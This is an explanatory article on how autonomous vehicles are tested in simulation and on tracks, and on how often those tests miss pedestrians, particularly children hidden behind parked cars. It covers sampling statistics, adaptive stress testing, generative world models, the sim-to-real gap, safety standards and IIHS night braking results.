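| Height | 0.9 to 1.5 m | The child's size in the image, and how much the parked car hides |
| Speed | 1 to 4 m/s | How soon the child reaches the car's path |
| Gap | 5 to 40 m | How far away the car is when the child comes into view |
| Light | Day, dusk, lit night, unlit night | How well the child stands out |
| Clothing | Five outfits | How well the child stands out |

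*A Tutorial on Sim-ATAV* (2019) describes an early testing tool in which a few lines of code set a pedestrian's walking speed, path, and shirt and trouser colours.

A test then goes through a loop:

1. The engineers define the scenario, for example a child 1 metre tall in a dark coat at dusk, who runs out at 3 m/s and freezes in the lane. The car is 25 metres away and travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph).
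2. The simulator works out where everything is and what the car's sensors would record.
3. The car's software processes this information and decides whether to brake or steer. The simulator moves the car and the child, then produces the next set of readings.
4. A scoring program records whether the car hit the child, how fast it was going, and how close it came.
5. A person or a search program uses the score to choose the next case.

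If the car responds in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s², as in the earlier kerb example, it needs 19.5 metres to stop and ends up 5.5 metres short of the child. If the detector misses the child for the first half second, the car hits them at about 4 m/s (15 km/h).

The score guides the search. If it records only collisions, a stop 10 centimetres short of the child counts the same as a stop 10 metres short, so the search program can't use the near miss to guide it towards a failure. Scores can also cover less serious faults. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an automated critic that looks for unsafe, illegal and uncomfortable driving, both on the road and in simulation.

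### Replaying and altering recorded drives

Engineers can start with a real drive in which a child came out from behind a parked car. They run the recorded sensor data through new software to check whether it detects the child sooner. Uber did something similar after the Tempe crash.

A recorded drive stops being a fair test of new driving software once the software brakes where the original car didn't. The images still show the view from a car that kept going, and the other road users don't respond to the braking. Waymo considers this kind of replay, called open-loop simulation, insufficient. It uses closed-loop simulation, in which the car's actions change what happens next. For example, a simulated child might jump back when the car brakes.

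Software can rebuild a recorded street in three dimensions and render the view from wherever the simulated car goes. Engineers can then make the child appear 5 metres closer, or add a second parked car. But the cameras recorded only part of the street, so the reconstruction becomes unreliable when the simulated car strays far from the original route. The method also needs a suitable recording to start from, and a fleet may have few recordings of children running into the road.

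### Grids and random samples

Without a recording, engineers can try every combination of a set of chosen values. Ten values each for height, speed and gap, with four light levels and five outfits, give 20,000 runs. Three more parameters with ten values each would raise that to 20 million. This method can also miss a failure that occurs only between two of the chosen values.

Random sampling avoids some of this growth in the number of runs. Suppose the car fails only when the child is under 1.1 metres tall, wears the darkest outfit, and appears at dusk when the car is between 20 and 25 metres away. If every value in the table is equally likely, one run in 420 meets all four conditions, and 1,000 random runs have a 91% chance of including at least one. Adding a parameter that doesn't affect whether the car fails would multiply the size of the grid but leave this chance unchanged.

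One failure in 420 runs doesn't mean one failure in 420 real encounters, since most children don't run into the road at dusk in dark coats. To estimate the real risk, engineers have to draw the parameters as often as they occur in traffic, and failures then become very rare. The number of runs they need is:

N = (1 − p) ÷ (p × r²)

Here p is the probability of failure and r is the relative error they will accept. For a one-in-a-million failure and an error of 10%:

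N ≈ 1 ÷ (0.000001 × 0.1²) = 100,000,000

If a system fails in one simulated run per million, estimating that rate to within about 10% takes about 100 million runs. These would produce about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically varies by about √100 = 10, or 10%. At ten seconds per run, 100 million runs add up to about 32 years of simulated driving. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives a similar example: estimating the probability of a one-in-a-thousand event to within 1% takes 10 million samples.

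The 10% is a standard error, so the estimate would fall within 10% of the true value only about two times in three. To be 95% confident of falling within that margin, engineers would need about 384 million runs.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, demonstrated it on software that stops aircraft from colliding. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total reward. When the method is used to test a car, the program controls the car's surroundings, so in the parked-car example it would decide how the child moves.

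Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. Their program controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of them. They set the rewards as follows:

- At each step before the end, the reward is −ln(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance between the program's action and typical behaviour.
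- If the run ends in a collision, the final reward is 0.
- If time runs out first, the final reward is −10,000, minus another 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian.

The large penalty pushes the program to cause a collision, and the small ones push it to do so through ordinary behaviour. The program would receive a smaller penalty for a child who runs straight into the road than for one who runs out, stops and doubles back.

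In one of the three set-ups, the program found a collision in which the pedestrian barely changed course or speed. Its total reward was −1.7, close to the maximum of 0. The car ignored everyone who had not yet stepped into the road, which left it too little time to brake. Koren and colleagues blamed the car and suggested that it look beyond the kerb. Uber's software similarly ignored objects labelled "other" until they were in the car's path.

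The best collisions in the other two set-ups scored −62 and −52, because a pedestrian had to turn towards the car. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrians for both collisions, and noted that such collisions don't help engineers improve the car.

Reinforcement learning needed between 800,000 and 1 million simulator steps per set-up. An older method, which builds a tree of possible actions, needed between 1.85 million and 1.6 billion steps, but those totals cover 100 repeated searches.

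Adaptive stress testing often finds crashes that the vehicle could not have avoided. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that it also tends to find the same kinds of failure repeatedly. When they built knowledge about driving into the search, it found a wider variety of failures.

Some crashes that seem unavoidable could be prevented if the car slowed down earlier. At 13.4 m/s, the car in the parked-car example can't stop within 15 metres even with a perfect detector, so an engineer might exclude gaps that short from the search. But a car that had slowed to 8 m/s beside the parked cars would need only 8.6 metres to stop, so the engineer would miss that the car was going too fast.

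### Importance sampling

Adaptive stress testing finds likely failures but doesn't estimate how often they happen. Importance sampling does. Engineers make dangerous cases more common in the simulator than on the road, then count each failure for less to compensate:

estimated failure probability = (1 ÷ N) × sum over all runs of F(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x)

Here x is the set of parameter values in a run, N is the number of runs, and F(x) is 1 if the car hits the child and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of those values is p(x) on real roads and q(x) in the simulator.

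Suppose a child steps out at a dangerous moment once in every 10,000 times a car passes a parked car, and the car hits 1% of those children. The overall risk is one in a million. Engineers make such a child appear in half of their runs, which is 5,000 times as often as on the road, so each collision counts as 1/5,000. In 20,000 runs they would expect 10,000 dangerous children and 100 collisions:

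(100 ÷ 5,000) ÷ 20,000 = 0.000001

This takes 20,000 runs instead of 100 million, for the same 10% error.

A perfect choice of q would remove all random error from the estimate, but *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) notes that engineers would already need to know the failure probability to make that choice.

A poor choice can be worse than plain sampling because it hides risks. Suppose the car also hits a child once in a million passes for a reason the engineers haven't considered, such as a detector that misses children sitting in the road, bringing the true risk to two in a million. The 10,000 runs without a dangerous child stepping out have only about a 1% chance of including one of these collisions, so the estimate will usually be half the true risk. If one does occur, it counts as about two collisions, and the estimate jumps to around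 fifty times the true risk.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Importance sampling also becomes harder in long runs, because a few runs with very large weights can dominate the estimate. A run's weight is the product of the ratios p ÷ q for all its steps. If each of 100 steps has a ratio of 0.9, the weight is about 0.00003, and if each has a ratio of 1.1, the weight is almost 14,000.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reduced this problem by letting the surrounding cars drive naturally nearly all the time. At selected moments, a neural network made one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The ratio differed from 1 only at those moments.

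The network was hard to train because very few moments in ordinary traffic affect whether there will be a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the rest. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on all the time steps with ordinary reinforcement learning failed to learn how to cause crashes.

The table shows how many runs each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence:

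| Test | Plain runs | Dense reinforcement learning | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

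Feng and colleagues used a Lincoln running Autoware for the track tests. The other traffic existed only in a simulator, which they synchronised with the real car's movements.

They checked the method most thoroughly on the two-lane highway. In 3.15 million accelerated runs, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic, but the weighted crash rate agreed with the rate from 234 million plain runs. The plain runs contained only about 37 crashes, so their crash rate was uncertain by more than a quarter. The agreement therefore rules out a large bias in the method but not a small one. The track results have no comparable check, because nobody could drive a real car around a track 25 million times.

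Training the network on traffic that it was controlling, a common approach in reinforcement learning, produced tests that underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed set of behaviours.

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) adjusted their sampling to the system's state at each moment. They estimated failure probability more accurately than earlier methods on four simulated systems.

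Feng and colleagues varied only the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles. They acknowledged that a full test would also vary things like weather, road signs and temporary changes to the road. Their search worked with the positions and speeds of vehicles, so it could find a dangerous cut-in but not a child in a dark coat whom the detector misses.

### Object lists and rendered images

Many simulators skip the detector and give the planner a list of every object's true position and speed. This is fast and a good way to test whether the planner makes sensible decisions. In the parked-car example, the list includes the child as soon as they come into view, so the car stops 5.5 metres short and passes the test.

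To test the detector as well, the simulator has to render what the cameras and lidar would record. Only a rendered test can reveal a collision caused by late detection. For example, the detector might miss the same child at first because they are small and dark and only one arm is visible. At ten frames a second, the car can still stop about 10 centimetres short of the child if the detector misses them in the first four frames, but it hits them if the detector misses them in the first five.

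A simulator's object list can include a child whom no sensor could see. Pathiraja and colleagues found that the CARLA simulator's built-in tool for extracting pedestrian boxes included people behind buildings, so they had to work out from the rendered image which pedestrians were in view. Without that step, a planner could slow down for a child who is still hidden, and the test would make the car look safer than it is.

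Engineers can make object lists more realistic by adding errors. Koren and colleagues altered the measured position and speed of each pedestrian but never removed anyone from the list. In the stop-sign study described earlier, Wang, Luo and colleagues went further and made a simulated car miss signs as often as real detectors had.

Deleting objects at random in a simulation can show how many missed frames a car can tolerate, but not which children a detector will miss, because the engineers chose the miss rate themselves. If they used the same rate for everyone, the simulation would also leave out any difference in how often the detector misses children and adults.

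Rendering takes more computing power than using object lists, so it makes sense to use both methods. Fast runs with object lists could show, for example, that a late detection matters most when the gap is between 20 and 25 metres. Engineers could then render mainly those cases, varying the light, the clothing and the child's height.

### Generated video and lidar

CARLA renders its streets with a game engine, so artists have to build every object in advance. Since 2025, companies have increasingly used generative world models. These networks learn from video how scenes look and change, then produce new sensor data in response to a car's actions. *GAIA-2* (2025), from the British company Wayve, generates video of British, American and German streets from several camera views at once.

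Waymo introduced its World Model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates camera and lidar data. Engineers can control the simulation through the car's driving, the layout of the road and the people on it, or a written description. For the parked-car test, they could place the parked car and the child in the scene, specify dusk in the written description, and let the software drive.

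The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into the data that a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo has shown it generating a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. But the announcement gives only examples, with no figures for how closely the generated data match real sensor readings or how often the simulation exposes a real fault.

Generated lidar is still uncommon. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that most world models work mainly with images, although production driving systems routinely combine cameras, lidar and radar. *HelloWorld* (2026), one of the newer exceptions, generates matching video for seven cameras and can add lidar. Its developers tested image quality, agreement between cameras, and how well the model follows instructions about where to put objects. *ZYT-World* (2026) also covers seven cameras, including four with fisheye lenses, and reproduces each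 lens's distortion. Its developers argue that generated data can replace part of road testing only if the data closely match the production car's cameras and timing.

NVIDIA (2026) has published more detailed measurements for OmniDreams, which generates camera video in real time. To check whether objects appeared where the simulator had specified, the researchers ran existing detectors on generated versions of 1,000 recorded clips. The real-time model scored 0.40 for vehicle detection, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and a slower version that generates whole clips in advance scored 0.38. For lane markings, the scores were 0.83 and 0.82. These figures show that NVIDIA made the model faster without making it less accurate, but not how far either version falls short of real video.

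There was no equivalent score for pedestrians, which matters for the parked-car test. A game engine records exactly which pixels belong to the child, but a generative model only receives an instruction to put a child in a certain place, and it may draw the child badly or leave them out. If the detector then finds nobody, the simulator could be at fault.

NVIDIA also compared four driving models in 501 scenes, using both OmniDreams and a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets. The models ranked in the same order by overall incident rate in both. The agreement is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because three of the four were the same model with four, two or one cameras. The comparison also tested OmniDreams only against reconstructions, not against actual driving.

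Wayve says early studies of GAIA-3, its successor to GAIA-2, found simulated results close to those from real driving, Autonomous Vehicle International reports. The company also says the new model cut the rejection rate for synthetic tests to a fifth of its previous level.

Some developers also use simulated failures for training. OpenDriveLab reports that further training with its World Engine system reduced a production driving model's simulated collision rate by 45.5% on a test platform with more than 10,000 scenarios. The model then drove about 200 km in Shanghai without a human having to take over. That is a short distance for a safety test, since the rate Feng and colleagues cite works out to roughly one crash every 850,000 km for American drivers.

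Independent tests of driving world models are starting to appear. *WorldLens* (2025) compares them on more than twenty measures, including one for how realistic pedestrians look. But a simulated child who looks realistic to people may be easier or harder for a detector to find than a real child. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging world models in safety-critical uses.

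Testers still need to choose cases carefully when they use generated worlds. OmniDreams can produce 105 frames a second for each of four cameras, using 16 NVIDIA data-centre processors. At ten frames per simulated second, it would take about three years to generate the 100 million plain runs.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Once engineers find a failure, they need to know what caused it. If the child in a failed test was short, wore dark clothes and appeared at dusk, any of these could be responsible. In a simulator, engineers can rerun the scene with the child in a yellow coat and everything else unchanged.

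Real photographs rarely allow such a controlled comparison. Pathiraja and colleagues tested the DETR detector on a large collection of photographs and found that it generally did better on people with lighter skin. When they left out photographs that showed people of different skin tones together, it did better on darker skin by most of their measures. Because the result depended on who else was in the picture, they also ran the CARLA tests described earlier, with one type of pedestrian at a time.

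To test gender and skin tone, the researchers chose pedestrians in similar clothes. Both made little difference, unlike body size. The skin-tone result is weak because they had only one pedestrian model for each tone. CARLA had about 50 pedestrians and no easy way to alter them, so the researchers couldn't dress the same person in different clothes.

*Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) keeps a single three-dimensional body and uses a generative model to change its surface appearance. Training detectors on a mix of the resulting images and real photographs improved detection in camera images. The same method would suit testing how clothing affects detection, since the body stays the same, but testing height would require a second body.

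Height is harder to isolate than clothing because it changes several things at once. A researcher has to decide what to hold constant. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, there are two useful comparisons between a child 1 metre tall and an adult 1.7 metres tall:

| Held constant | Child | Adult | What a difference in miss rate would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 17 m away, 59 pixels tall | 17 m away, 100 pixels tall | The car is more likely to miss a child at that distance |
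| Height in the image | 10 m away, 100 pixels tall | 17 m away, 100 pixels tall | Something other than image height affects detection |

The second comparison could help show how much of the gap that Li and colleagues found between children and adults comes from size.

The parked car complicates both comparisons because it hides more of a child than of an adult. Researchers should remove it to study how the detector responds to height alone, but keep it to test whether the whole system protects children, since part of the danger of being short is being hidden by objects like parked cars.

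It also helps to record details about every simulated pedestrian, so that researchers can compare pedestrians who match in every recorded respect except one. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) used 7,394 CARLA images with records of each pedestrian's distance, size in the image and body model, how much of the pedestrian was visible, and how accurately a network had outlined them.

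Even in a simulator, changing one setting can have side effects. Pathiraja and colleagues noticed that adding clouds in CARLA made the sky darker but the street brighter. A researcher who compared sunny and cloudy runs without checking the images could have credited the clouds with an improvement that came from the extra light.

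## How much does passing a simulated test prove?

A pass shows that the software handled one case in one simulator. It is weaker evidence that the software will work on the road, because a real child may be harder to detect than a simulated one. In a 2026 experiment with a small rover, 58 of 61 simulated failures also happened on the real robot. But the real robot failed 28 of the 59 tests it had passed in simulation.

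The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the world, and even a small gap can change a result. In the parked-car test from the previous section, if the detector misses the child in the first four frames, the car barely stops in time. If a real child's coat causes the detector to miss two more frames, the car hits the child at about 6 m/s (22 km/h).

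### Why simulated sensors differ from real ones

Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed testing experts at nine companies in six countries. The experts said materials, reflections, lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour were hard to simulate.

Simulators can misrepresent clothing, lighting and movement, all of which can affect whether a detector finds a child. A wet raincoat reflects laser pulses differently from dry wool, so a simulator that treats all clothing alike will give the child the wrong number of lidar points. At dusk, a real camera lengthens its exposure and amplifies its signal, which blurs a running child and adds noise, while a simulator may draw the same child with sharp edges. Simulated pedestrians often repeat a few recorded walks, but a real child may hop, crouch or turn back halfway.

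*Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) reports that the cars in a digital twin, a simulated copy of a real place, were 15% shorter than real ones and returned half as many lidar points. When detectors trained on simulated data processed real scans, two thirds of their confident pedestrian detections were actually street clutter. The twin didn't contain that clutter, so a test inside it could not have revealed those false alarms.

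The software in a simulated test can also differ from the software in the car. One engineer told Song and colleagues that a model may behave differently after his company compresses it to fit a car's computer. If the simulated test uses the uncompressed model, it tests a slightly different detector from the one on the road.

### Scenes that look right but are physically wrong

Generative world models can produce more realistic images than a game engine, but the motion they show can still be impossible. In *VehDyn*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) had 12 video models generate manoeuvres such as emergency braking and lane changes. They recovered the car's motion from each video and compared it with a detailed simulation of its tyres and suspension.

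Ten of the models came within 20% of the reference score for the car's path. None reached 92% of the reference score for dynamics, which measured whether the motion was possible with the available grip and whether it changed correctly when, for example, the road was more slippery. Visual quality was only weakly related to physical accuracy.

A generated emergency stop can therefore look smooth but have the wrong stopping distance. In the kerb example, the car that labelled the child as an adult stopped with half a metre to spare. A 5% error in its 12.8-metre braking distance would be 64 centimetres, enough to change whether a test this close ends in a stop or a collision.

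*A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in generated videos of crashes. Videos that looked good often broke physical laws badly. One check was whether the vehicles' total kinetic energy rose on impact, which doesn't happen in a real collision.

Generative models can also depict people incorrectly. *BodyBridge* (2026) measured how often a model turned a simulated pedestrian to face the opposite way, which could mislead software that predicts where the person will walk. The researchers also trained a pedestrian detector with each of nine versions of a set of about 900 generated images. The versions differed only in appearance. Those with more accurate body poses tended to produce better detectors (rank correlation 0.81), but even the most accurate version barely changed average precision, and less accurate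 ones lowered it.

### The same tests in simulation and in reality

The most direct way to measure the gap between simulation and reality is to run the same cases in both. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this with a full-size Lincoln running Apollo, an open-source driving system. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. In about 2% of 1,294 simulated cases, the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of the car's centre, which the researchers counted as unsafe.

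They then tested seven cases on a track with a moving dummy, for 23 runs in total. The two cases that had failed in simulation led to unsafe behaviour in 5 of 8 runs, including a collision in which Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The five cases that had passed led to unsafe behaviour in 1 of 15 runs. In that run, the dummy came within 1.94 metres of the car's centre, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

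For the rover experiment in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) disrupted parts of the robot's camera images in 60 ways and checked whether it left its track. They ran each disruption twice in simulation and compared both results with what the real robot did.

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) used a small car with two driving systems. One found obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor, and the other used a single network to turn camera images into driving commands. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes similar checks on drones, though those faults had more to do with changes of flight mode than with perception.

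| Study | System | Simulated failures that also occurred in reality | Simulated passes that failed in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | Full-size car | 5 of 8 | 1 of 15 |
| Sohail and colleagues | Rover | 58 of 61 | 28 of 59 |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues | Small car, depth sensor | n/a | 4 of 8 |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues | Small car, camera, familiar room | 0 of 5 | n/a |
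| Lambertenghi and colleagues | Small car, camera, new room | n/a | 3 of 3 |
| *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* | Drone | 4 of 6 | n/a |

The small-car rows leave out the easiest course, which both systems completed every time in simulation and in reality.

The depth-sensor result is the clearest evidence about perception. When the researchers gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, the real car completed all eight runs, so its four failures came from perception. Those failures didn't appear in simulation because the simulated sensor data was cleaner. The camera network had the opposite problem in the familiar room. It was trained on real images, so the simulated ones may have been out of distribution.

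These samples are small, so one failure in 15 track runs is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 32%. Track tests are also slow. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up the equipment, and another half-day for around 25 runs.

The rover's real track had tighter turns than the simulated one, which probably caused some of the 28 unexpected failures.

The same test can also pass in one simulator and fail in another. *SimFusion* (2026) took a sample of emergency-braking tests that had passed in a simple simulator and reran them in a more detailed one, where 20% failed.

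There is much less research on simulated pedestrians than on simulated traffic. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Fifty dealt with the realism of surrounding traffic and 12 with the realism of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. None of the experiments in the table compared children with adults, so they can't show whether simulators are more misleading about children than about adults.

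### Why a failure is more useful than a pass

Engineers can replay a simulated failure, find out whether the detector or the planner caused it, and try the same case on a track. If the failure was a quirk of the simulator, they have lost some time. A false pass is more dangerous because nobody has a reason to investigate it until the car encounters a similar child on the road.

One confirmed failure disproves the claim that the car always stops for a child in the tested situation, but no number of simulated passes can prove it, because every run may leave out the same real-world condition.

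But the rover's 58 out of 61 can overstate how reliable a simulated failure is. The real rover failed with 43 of the 60 disruptions, so predicting failure every time would have been right 72% of the time. Overall, the simulator predicted 67% of the real failures and wrongly predicted failure in 9% of the safe cases.

Suppose a simulator with those error rates tests 1,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous in reality. It fails 67 of the dangerous cases and about 80 of the safe ones, so fewer than half of the cases it fails are actually dangerous. It passes about 850 cases, including 33 dangerous ones. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a case is dangerous from 10% to about 4%. Running the same case again may lower it very little further, since the simulator will probably repeat its errors.

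### How engineers check a simulator

Checking that simulated images look like real ones isn't enough. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) points out that image-quality scores measure how similar two images look, not whether a detector interprets them the same way. Its researchers therefore also took detectors trained on real images and ran them on the generated ones.

Matching detections can be misleading because the detector may rely on different features in real and simulated images. For example, it might find a real child by her legs but the simulated one by an unnaturally sharp outline. Hiding the legs would then affect only the real result. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) proposes checking which parts of matched real and simulated images determine the system's decisions.

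A simulated lidar scan can get a high similarity score without modeling any objects. In *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, copying how densely the points were spread was enough to match real scans as closely as real scans matched each other.

Another approach is to combine simulation with real driving. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco inserted virtual obstacles into live data from the small car's sensors while the real car drove. This reproduced the real failure count in every table row taken from their study. Testers could use this method to see how a real car responds to a child without endangering anyone, but the child would still be simulated.

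Engineers can also use simulation to get more from a limited number of real tests. *Sim2Val* (2025) pairs real runs with simulated versions of the same runs, measures how closely their results agree, and uses many further simulated runs to sharpen the real-world estimate. With plenty of simulated runs, the standard formula for this technique is:

remaining variance = original variance × (1 − correlation²)

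If the correlation between simulated and real results is 0.8, the variance falls to 36% of what it was, so 36 paired real runs give about as precise an estimate as 100 real runs alone. But this works less well for very rare failures. If a car fails once in a million runs, a few hundred pairs will probably contain no failures, in which case engineers can't measure how well the simulator predicts them.

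### The cases nobody thought of

Even a perfect simulator would test only the cases somebody gave it. The parked-car test could cover every combination of its five parameters without including a child lying on a skateboard.

"100% coverage" means only that the tests included every case on a list. Song and colleagues found that companies keep adding cases to the list from road data and scenario generators, but none of the people they interviewed had an established way to decide when it was long enough.

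Road data can at least give a rough idea of how much is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, works like this:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total events

If a fleet records 10,000 unusual events and 300 kinds appear only once, about 3% of future unusual events will be of a kind the engineers haven't recorded. This estimate assumes that future roads resemble past ones. It also covers only events that somebody noticed, and a car that fails to detect a child on the pavement but drives past safely may record nothing unusual.

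### Could developers just drive more miles?

Driving on real roads avoids the sim-to-real gap, but deaths are so rare that it takes an enormous distance to measure them. If the true death rate is p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−pn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning in 2016 to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

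n ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. If one death occurred, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover the 275 million miles.

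Fleets have grown since then, and by 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. But a company can't drive that far on public roads before releasing its cars there, and a major software update may make the earlier miles less relevant.

Testing a claim about children takes far more driving. Suppose, for illustration, that child pedestrians account for 1% of road deaths. Their death rate would be 1.09 per 10 billion miles, and showing that a fleet did no worse would take 27.5 billion miles without a child pedestrian's death. RAND's 100 cars would need more than 1,200 years to drive that far.

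Developers can count encounters instead of miles. To show that a car hits fewer than one in 1,000 children who run in front of it, they would need about 3,000 such encounters without a collision. Nobody could stage these with real children, which is a strong reason to use simulation. By the same formula, 3 million simulated encounters without a collision would show a collision rate below one in a million. But that result applies only to the simulator and the mix of cases the engineers chose, and more runs don't make either one more realistic.

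### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as when a detector works as designed but misses a child in a dark coat. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard sets no universal number of miles or simulated runs.

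*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) deals with learned components. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by an AI system's inadequate outputs or by other errors. ISO's description of an earlier draft lists data quality and completeness, testing methods, and the evidence needed for a safety argument. The document focuses on machine learning in general and doesn't go into the details of deep neural networks.

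UL 4600, whose current edition is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, with evidence for each claim. Phil Koopman, the lead technical contributor, said in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that "we're not standardizing the product". The first edition included long lists of prompts to help developers notice hazards, but the lists can remind a developer to consider children on skateboards only if someone thought to include them.

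Governments are taking a similar approach. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted its first global rules for automated driving. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must also test on tracks and real roads, write a safety case and monitor their vehicles after release. A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said the rules rely more on these measures than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

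The published scopes and summaries of the three standards and the UN rules don't mention any requirement to report results by age, sex, skin tone or disability. Their detailed clauses may still call for developers to consider such groups, and some track tests use child-sized dummies. But neither would necessarily measure how often a system misses children.

An average miss rate can hide a large gap between children and adults if their results aren't also reported separately. Children made up so few of the pedestrians in Li and colleagues' tests that including them raised the overall miss rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

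## What have track tests and accidents shown about vehicles and robots in use?

Track tests published in 2025 found that some production cars still fail to brake for pedestrians in the dark, and that reflective clothing can make this worse. When self-driving cars have hit a child or passed a stopped school bus, they had usually detected something, and the fault was more likely in how they drove than in detection. But much of the evidence for this comes from the companies themselves.

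### Night tests with a mannequin

Most new cars have pedestrian automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function that brakes when it detects an imminent collision with a pedestrian. These systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads, according to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. The American motoring club AAA reports in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) that about 77% of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night.

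In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small SUVs from 2023 for IIHS. Each car drove at 40 km/h (25 mph) towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk under three levels of street lighting: none, 10 lux, and the 20 lux that federal guidance recommends for crosswalks. The researchers dressed the mannequin in black, in white, in a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints.

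The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of its trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%, which was a single trial. These are the average reductions in speed with low-beam headlights:

| Car | Street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
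| Honda | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru | All three | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% to 100% |

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the reflective strips. Strips on the joints help human drivers recognise a walking person, because people are good at identifying how a body moves. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars' software may have registered the strips on black clothing as separate pieces instead of a whole person, but they say the cause is unclear. Road workers wear similar strips, but usually on bright fabric, which the study did not test.

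Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that did not respond to the strips failed to brake despite having a sensor that doesn't depend on how clothing looks.

The 84% and 88% aren't estimates of how often these cars would hit real pedestrians at night. Half of the low-beam conditions involved reflective clothing, which most pedestrians don't wear. The researchers also ended a set of trials early when a car repeatedly failed to respond or repeatedly stopped in time.

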